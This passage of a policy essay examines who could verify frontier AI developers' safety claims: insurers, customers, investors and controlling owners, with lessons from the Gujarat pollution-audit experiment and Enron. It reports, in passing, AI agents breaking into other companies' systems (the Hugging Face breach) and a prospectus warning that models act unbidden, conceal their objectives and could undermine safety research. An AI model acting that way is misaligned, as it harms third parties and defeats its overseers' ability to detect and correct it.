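OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a press report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025), though another source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than 1% of OpenAI's recent annualised revenue. The company has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer it would own. A captive would pay claims with OpenAI's money, so it wouldn't give any outsider a financial reason to check OpenAI's safety.

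Victims' insurers might also pressure developers. An insurer that pays for a break-in can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused it. An insurer with many small claims would have more reason to sue than any one victim.

### The case for insurers as verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers and have insurers check their safety. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that letting developers choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs) creates a conflict of interest. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers could shop for a generous credit rating. He also doubts that licensing IVOs would solve the problem, because officials would need the expertise to spot lenient assessments,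 and supporters of IVOs want private verifiers partly because governments lack that expertise.

These supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation that tests the safety of electrical and other products. Manufacturers pay UL, yet people trust its mark. Weil thinks the supporters have drawn the wrong lesson, since UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to fire insurers. The insurers backed UL from its start in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down and needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous.

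Weil argues that manufacturers could later take over paying for the tests without making them unreliable, because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt. Someone buying a toaster doesn't want it to start a fire in their kitchen, so the manufacturer needs a safety mark that buyers have reason to trust. A company that buys an AI agent has less reason to care whether the agent breaks into somebody else's computers, so its demand for safety is a weaker check on the tester.

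Car insurance is a closer comparison. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a driver hits a pedestrian. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Drivers might not have paid for that research themselves.

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. The insurer would assess the developer, perhaps through an outside specialist, and could attach safety conditions to the policy. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the developer to another insurer if it charged too much. Policies would normally last a year, and a major training run or the release of a model's weights would prompt a new assessment.

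Critics say insurers can't price such a policy without a record of past losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before such a record existed. They can charge more when they are uncertain, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to inspect.

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to look for faults because its own money is at stake, but it pays only if the developer is legally liable. If a court decided that Hugging Face couldn't recover purely financial losses, OpenAI's insurer would owe nothing for them and would have little reason to prevent a similar break-in. Compulsory insurance would therefore need liability rules that cover the harms people want verifiers to look for.

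Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, it took about 20 years to mature without developing the means to verify clients' security and make them improve it. A dozen frontier developers should be easier to inspect than thousands of ordinary businesses, but only if insurers can get access to them and hire people who understand what they find, and such people are already scarce.

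AIUC offers an early test of Weil's idea. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests AI agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that co-founder Rune Kvist wants companies that pass the audit to get better insurance terms. Critics see a conflict of interest, because AIUC gains a potential insurance client when it certifies an agent. AIUC's founders answer that the company would directly bear losses on agents it certifies. How convincing this is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passing it to the insurers at Lloyd's of London that back it.

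### Losses too large or too rare to price

Weil admits that insurance would work less well for catastrophes. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If its insurer has to pay at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. The chance that no such catastrophe will happen in 20 years is also 98%, so an insurer that ignored the risk could charge less than its more careful competitors and would probably never be proved wrong. Competition would then encourage the leniency that Weil wants to prevent.

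Even moderate losses become hard to insure when they happen together. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and would rarely see more than 130. If the losses all come from a single fault that affects every business, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a $400–500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of claims from the same failure.

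Weil proposes several remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and the government could cover part of the largest losses. Courts could also order a developer to pay punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe it had risked.

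Sharing the cost would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But a government guarantee could make developers less careful unless the government charged them according to risk, and that would take expertise Weil hoped the government wouldn't need. California law generally stops insurers from paying punitive damages, so using such damages to penalize near misses would put pressure on developers there but give insurers little reason to inspect them.

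Weil's best reply is that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and they would also help against a far more dangerous agent. The reply works less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the insurer might never receive a small claim as a warning. Someone would still need to assess the catastrophic risk directly.

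### OpenAI's sales after the breach

If customers punish developers for harming strangers, the effect might show up in sales. OpenAI's reported sales grew so quickly that customers at first seemed not to mind the Hugging Face breach. In mid-August, its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was more than $40 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). In late September, it was almost $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026).

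The second figure was wrong, or at least not comparable with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (Hindustan Times) explains that investors had apparently added 70% growth to the $40 billion estimate for August. But PYMNTS had described the 70% as growth since the start of July, so the August figure already included some of it.

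The August figure may have been too high as well. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* reports that investors had adjusted it to match Anthropic's accounting, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud companies. Comparing $40 billion with $50 billion therefore doesn't reliably show how much OpenAI grew between August and September.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by around 50% to $10 billion between the second and third quarters, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The breach became public early in the third quarter, so customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers straight away. Growth then stalled, and at the end of November annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*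 (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

Neither the growth nor the stall shows whether customers punished OpenAI. During the summer, OpenAI cut some prices and saw strong demand for its coding tools, and in September it launched GPT-6, which was well received. If it would have reached $55 billion without the breach, then the breach cost it $5 billion a year, even though its sales were rising quickly. The later stall might equally have happened without any safety problem. Large customers may also have yearly contracts, which would delay any effect on sales.

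Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't clearly show whether worries about rogue agents drive customers away. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow for the company. He mainly blames customers' dislike of some of its models and a problem with data retention. Anthropic's models had broken into other companies too, so a customer worried about rogue agents had no obvious reason to switch to Anthropic from OpenAI.

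Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the renewal rates of customers whose contracts ended just before the breach and soon after it, and by asking those who left why they did. For now, OpenAI's sales are consistent with the studies of British financial firms, which found that harm to third parties did little damage to reputation. They are also consistent with a moderate penalty concealed by faster growth.

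### Arbitration clauses and liability caps

Customers could also use their bargaining power to demand a fair way of settling disputes. Large businesses can negotiate their own terms, but the standard terms for individual users have mostly protected the developer. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required American users to arbitrate most disputes unless they opted out within 30 days, and barred them from joining class actions. They also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms at the time sent disputes to courts in San Francisco but also capped liability. Developers revise these terms often.

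OpenAI says it has more than a billion weekly users, so a major disaster caused by an AI system would probably hurt many people who had accepted OpenAI's terms. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, OpenAI might argue that an injured ChatGPT user had to bring a claim in arbitration, even though the injury had nothing to do with using ChatGPT. A court might reject that argument, but the user would have to spend time and money fighting it.

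The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove that a developer had been careless or its model defective. It would cover events such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, allow class actions, and cancel contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's losses.

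The Institute argues that victims can't prove what happened when the developer keeps the evidence to itself. Forced arbitration could make this worse. It often gives each side less access to the other's documents, and because the proceedings are usually private, evidence that one victim obtains might never reach the next. Class-action waivers add to the difficulty by making people with the same complaint bring separate cases, each of which may be too expensive to pursue.

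Arbitration can also be quicker and cheaper than court, and strict liability would leave less for the victim to prove. But a ban on forced arbitration could stop developers from requiring arbitration in advance while still letting victims choose it after being harmed or accept a developer's standing offer to arbitrate.

If a state passed the bill, its ban might not survive in court. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements. Congress could make an exception, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims. Even then, the bill would help only after a catastrophe. If a faulty agent deleted a business's databases, the business would still have to follow its contract with the developer.

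## Investors and controlling owners

Lawsuits, fines and delayed releases can reduce the value of a developer's shares. Investors therefore have a clearer reason than most customers to want safety claims checked, even when the people at risk are strangers. But at each of the leading developers, one person or a small group can outvote or bypass everyone else.

### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of share.

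| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

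The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them control it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A founder keeps a say until they have sold or given away 98% of the stock they held at the offering (Mint, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*).

Anthropic intends the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could. Those directors could also order an outside audit without asking shareholders. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

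The founders also help choose directors. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the board, even if the Trust had also lost its power.

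OpenAI's shares aren't listed. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that California sued along with the company, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced both stakes, but the Foundation's power over the board doesn't depend on how many shares it holds. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing their own decisions at the company.

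Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Elon Musk holds a majority of SpaceX's votes. An outside investor who wanted an audit would therefore have to persuade one person at Meta or xAI, at least one of two at Google, and up to four at Anthropic.

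Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD and the chipmaker TSMC were among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering, according to trend's *Anthropic-Börsengang*. Even without votes, they have influence because Anthropic needs their chips and data centres. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists at least $110 billion for Amazon and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, which is also a competitor.

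A supplier could make an audit a condition of delivering chips, and Anthropic would find that hard to refuse. But suppliers earn more when Anthropic trains larger models, so an audit that delayed a training run would reduce their sales.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It had priced its shares at $83 the day before, above its expected range, and raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. It was the largest share offering on record. The price rose 17% to $97.17 on the first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

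Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus, which lists 88 risks over more than 90 pages. The first is that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody directed. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives and behaviour. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the models also increasingly do Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

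Anthropic admits that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and might then have to withdraw the model at significant cost. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* criticises the company for seeking ordinary users while acknowledging that the effects on them are poorly understood.

After an incident, Anthropic could lose customers and revenue and owe damages. The company says it may be unable to insure some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Shareholders could then bear losses that insurance would normally help cover. They would not have to pay victims themselves, but their shares could become worthless.

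Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting the embedded programme for outside evaluators but making any wider slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Dario Amodei sounded more willing to act alone on the day of the offering. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions may be compatible, since Anthropic could delay an unsafe model without slowing its research overall. Neither position gives shareholders a right to an audit.

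### Conditions before the money arrives

An investor in a private company can refuse to pay until the company accepts the investor's terms. These commonly include a board seat, regular information, a veto over certain decisions, and payment in stages. SoftBank used staged payments with OpenAI in 2025, when it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but kept the right to provide much less if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. An investor could similarly make part of its payment conditional on an audit.

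Under Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had developed artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended on whether OpenAI had done this, and Microsoft presumably wanted the panel because a lot of money depended on the answer. A claim that a model is safe seldom affects what an investor receives so directly.

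Investors also have less leverage when many others want to invest. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering and still had $131 billion. It could easily have done without an investor that insisted on an inconvenient audit.

### What a listed company must disclose

A listed company publishes audited accounts every year and unaudited results every quarter, and reports certain events within four business days. Before shares go on sale, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, can ask the company to substantiate its claims or explain a risk more fully, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The SEC doesn't vouch for the resulting disclosures. An accounting firm must audit the financial statements, but nobody outside the company has to check what the company writes about safety.

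These duties can still produce useful information about safety when safety affects revenue. Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its rules. On revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, that is $1.7–2.3 billion. The figure suggests that Anthropic has trouble keeping prohibited users out and would lose substantial revenue if it succeeded.

Companies can more easily omit harm to outsiders from their disclosures to investors than harm to themselves. The SEC requires a company to promptly disclose a cyber incident if it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, but the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agents broke into a firm like Hugging Face, the developer might not have to report the break-in under that rule. It could also argue that a few million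 dollars of damage was immaterial to a company worth more than a trillion.

### Resolutions and hidden support

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting. Under SEC thresholds set in 2020, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or as little as $2,000 for three years. Most such resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore one that passes, though a large vote may embarrass it. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering couldn't propose one until November 2027, but employees and early investors may already have held theirs long enough.

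A controlling owner's votes can hide how much support a resolution has among other shareholders. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Meta report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, and about 17% of votes cast supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled 61% of the votes, presumably opposed it. If so, and if every shareholder voted, the proposal won about 44% of the votes he didn't control (0.17 / 0.39).

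Outside support was probably higher still, because small shareholders often don't vote and Zuckerberg presumably does. If outside shareholders cast 80% of their votes, they accounted for 31.2 of the 92.2 points cast. Support of 17% would then be 15.7 points, or about half of the outside vote.

Apple and Microsoft have no controlling owner, so their vote results are easier to interpret. About 37% of votes at Apple in early 2024 supported a report on its use of AI, and about 36% at Microsoft that December supported a report on how it obtains training data. Outside shareholders at Meta seem to have been at least as interested, even though Meta's published figure was less than half as high. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed.

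The same calculation for Anthropic must include the founders' ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion of them, and the company's valuation implies a total of roughly 18 billion shares and options. Those shares add nearly five points to the founders' 50.1%, giving them about 55% of the votes. The true figure may be a little higher because partners' Class N shares can't vote. If the founders opposed it, a resolution with 20% of all votes would have about 44% of the outside vote, and one with every outside vote would still lose 55 to 45.

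Few shareholder resolutions on AI have called for anything like an audit. In 2025, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, proposed that Apple and Meta report on the data they use for AI, and both proposals failed. A 2024 proposal at Alphabet came closer. It called for an independent assessment of how the company's AI-driven advertising affects human rights, though not of the dangers of frontier models, and it also failed. In November 2025, SEC staff said they would stop ruling on most disputes over excluding proposals, which made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot in 2026.

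There is no public evidence that a major investor has demanded a third-party audit of a frontier developer's safety claims, by shareholder resolution or as a condition of funding. Private contracts may contain such demands, but investors have had little visible effect on existing audits.

This is somewhat surprising, because a large pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic and in thousands of other businesses loses money when Anthropic's agents damage one of those businesses. But index funds compete on low fees and have little money for studying each company's risks. Many have also become less willing to support resolutions on social issues. Vanguard, one of the largest, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the 2024 proxy season.

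### Lawsuits over safety claims

Shareholders can sue even if a controlling owner has enough votes to defeat their resolutions. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $60 because a false safety claim came to light, buyers of all 980 million shares could together claim up to about $22.5 billion in damages.

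Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably investigated the claims, but the company has no such defence. An outside audit would help them show this, so the banks have their own reason to ask for one before an offering.

For statements made outside an offering, shareholders generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances, which might well include Amodei's promise not to bend to pressure, but a number is easier to challenge. A court can find even a true statement misleading if it leaves out facts that would change its meaning, so Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2" might be open to challenge, given its private estimate.

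Warning investors about a risk only partly protects a company from shareholder lawsuits. Alphabet warned that security failures could harm its business when, according to shareholders, it already knew that a flaw had exposed users' data. A federal appeals court let their case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. This may be one reason Anthropic says in its first risk factor that its models have misbehaved and may do so again, rather than only that they might misbehave.

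These lawsuits compensate shareholders, and they depend on a fall in the share price. The studies of British financial firms found that news of harm to third parties barely hurt share prices. If markets treat AI developers the same way, a misleading statement about risks to third parties may cause no loss that shareholders can sue over.

### What directors must watch for

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks and not to ignore warnings. Violations are hard to prove because ordinary carelessness isn't enough. In 2019, though, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, who had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two fatal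 crashes for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

A frontier developer's board would struggle to argue that the safety of its models is a minor matter. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose two current members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. The committee helps directors show that they monitor the risk, and reading an outside auditor's reports would help more. But directors who received a bad report and did nothing would be worse off than if they had never commissioned an audit. In the earlier model, directors' duty to monitor risk raises both *s*, the cost of refusing an audit, and *L*, the cost of a bad finding.

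State audit laws could make this duty more effective. Delaware courts are most receptive to shareholder lawsuits when directors knowingly let a company break the law, and a small fine doesn't excuse them. From 2028, a large developer's board that chose to skip its Illinois audit could therefore face such a lawsuit on top of the $1 million penalty.

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect board minutes and materials if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Those materials could include an evaluator's report that went to the board, though the company could insist that shareholders keep it confidential.

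Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people their conduct affects. Those people, such as somebody whose computer an AI agent attacked, can't sue to enforce this duty. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A fund could easily meet that requirement at Anthropic.

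### Refusing checks and accepting them

Concentrated control makes it easy to refuse an audit. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical Los Angeles Times column, argues that public shareholders will have to trust the founders to do the right thing. The same is true at Meta and Google, whose founders can reject any audit proposal without any outside investor's support.

But control can also protect an owner who wants to do something expensive. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. If an ordinary company gave outsiders access to its secrets, investors who feared leaks might revolt. Anthropic's founders could give METR access, and accept an awkward report weeks before the offering, without worrying about such a revolt.

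How far to trust Anthropic depends on which of its choices one considers. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei gives examples of decisions that cost the company money, including delaying a powerful model called Mythos, declining to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. His critic Nathan Calvin points out that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral promise to pause if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and also cites a draft bill that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices were costly but thinks its efforts are still inadequate.

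Anthropic's founders also face financial pressure. Each holds roughly 240 million shares, so an audit finding that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each of them more than $200 million on paper. Their non-binding pledges to give away most of their wealth may weaken that pressure, but the company must also fund its computing contracts.

Voting control alone doesn't predict what an owner will accept. The founders of Google and Meta can outvote all other shareholders in their companies, yet Google signed the full European code, including its outside evaluations, and Meta declined. The difference must come from what the owners want or what consequences they expect from refusing.

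A committed owner could also withdraw consent to audits later. Four of Anthropic's founders could change their minds, or a successor could have different priorities. The founders could reduce that risk by writing an audit duty into the company's charter, with the Trust choosing the auditor and receiving the full report. Removing the duty would then require the Trust's consent. The founders would give up some control, but outside shareholders would have better evidence than a promise that the founders mean well.

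## Financial audits and the Gujarat experiment: who pays the auditor

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and so would the FRONTIER Act. Evidence on how much this matters comes from older fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants and measured the results. In the United States, Congress let companies keep paying their accountants but created a board to inspect the accountants' work.

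### When honesty costs the auditor a client

Suppose an auditor finds a problem that its client would rather hide. If the auditor reports it, it may lose business worth *B*, which includes future fees from this client and from others that want a lenient auditor. If it hides the problem, someone finds out with probability *q*, and the auditor then pays a penalty *F*, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of its licence. An auditor that cares only about money will report the problem only if

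*qF* > *B*

In an invented example, a client brings the auditor $300,000 in profit a year, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five more years. An unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, so *B* is $600,000. If 5% of false reports are discovered, the penalty has to exceed $12 million to keep the auditor honest. If 20% are discovered, it has to exceed only $3 million. If the client can't dismiss the auditor or influence its future work, *B* falls to almost nothing and a small penalty is enough.

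Many auditors are honest for other reasons, and some clients will pay more for a report that outsiders trust. But there is evidence that money matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

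### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant that might pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited in three different seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The written rules were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, a limit that Illinois lacks. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped measurements.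 The regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They used all 473 eligible plants they identified in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
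- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

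Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants that chose their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution under both systems.

The old system produced many false reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but 59% of plants exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors were especially likely to report readings just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean.

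| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell by around 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms. Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit.

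Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Limiting the influence of readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

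The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit. An accurate report therefore gave a very dirty plant good reason to clean up, but gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to do so.

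About three in ten plants filed no report under the new system, roughly the same share as under the old one, despite the threat of closure. The results suggest that some especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file under the old system. More honest audits give the worst offenders more reason to refuse, so the penalty for refusing has to be credible.

### Which change made the difference?

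The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements each contributed, because every plant under the new system got all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the measures separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a higher fee might only increase the auditors' profits. Repeat measurements would raise *q*, but auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would reduce *B*, but an auditor whose fee was too low would still skip the measurements.

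When accuracy pay started a year later, reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors, which had been falling, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This fits with auditors becoming more honest, but the researchers didn't randomize which auditors got accuracy pay, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions, and that the results could fade after two years, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who check their measurements.

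Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four researchers' own network. India's national audit rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance. If regulators come to rely on those audits, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

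### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, after the 1929 crash ruined many investors. Managers know far more about a company's finances than its shareholders do. Thousands of shareholders can't each inspect the books, but one auditor can do it for all of them. However, managers usually chose that auditor and could replace it.

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001, it admitted that it had overstated its profits over several years by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

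That $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. The partner in charge of the account had much more to lose if Enron left. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and wrote in their notes that its fees might reach $100 million a year. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about an in-house Andersen expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off the account.

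Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients left and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In the inequality, the penalty *F* was the loss of the entire firm, but the decision-makers apparently thought *q* was low.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. By then WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen had also audited, had admitted to an even larger fraud. The Act made three changes that matter here:

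- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.
- It barred auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems.
- It required a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to hire and oversee the auditor and set its pay.

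The committee and the ban on other services reduce *B*, and inspections raise *q*. But the company still pays its auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt this rule. The Act did create a central fund like Gujarat's, financed by a levy mostly on listed companies, but the fund pays the PCAOB's inspectors instead of the auditors.

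The victims of false accounts are investors, who had unusual influence because companies need to raise money from them. Companies therefore also had a reason to want accounts that investors would believe. Gujarat is closer to AI in this respect, because people living downstream of a textile plant mostly don't buy its cloth. A court had to introduce the audits there.

### Are company audits better now?

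The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others every three years. Its inspectors mainly study an auditor's records of its work rather than redo the whole audit. They count an audit as deficient if the auditor gathered too little evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its latest report on Deloitte.

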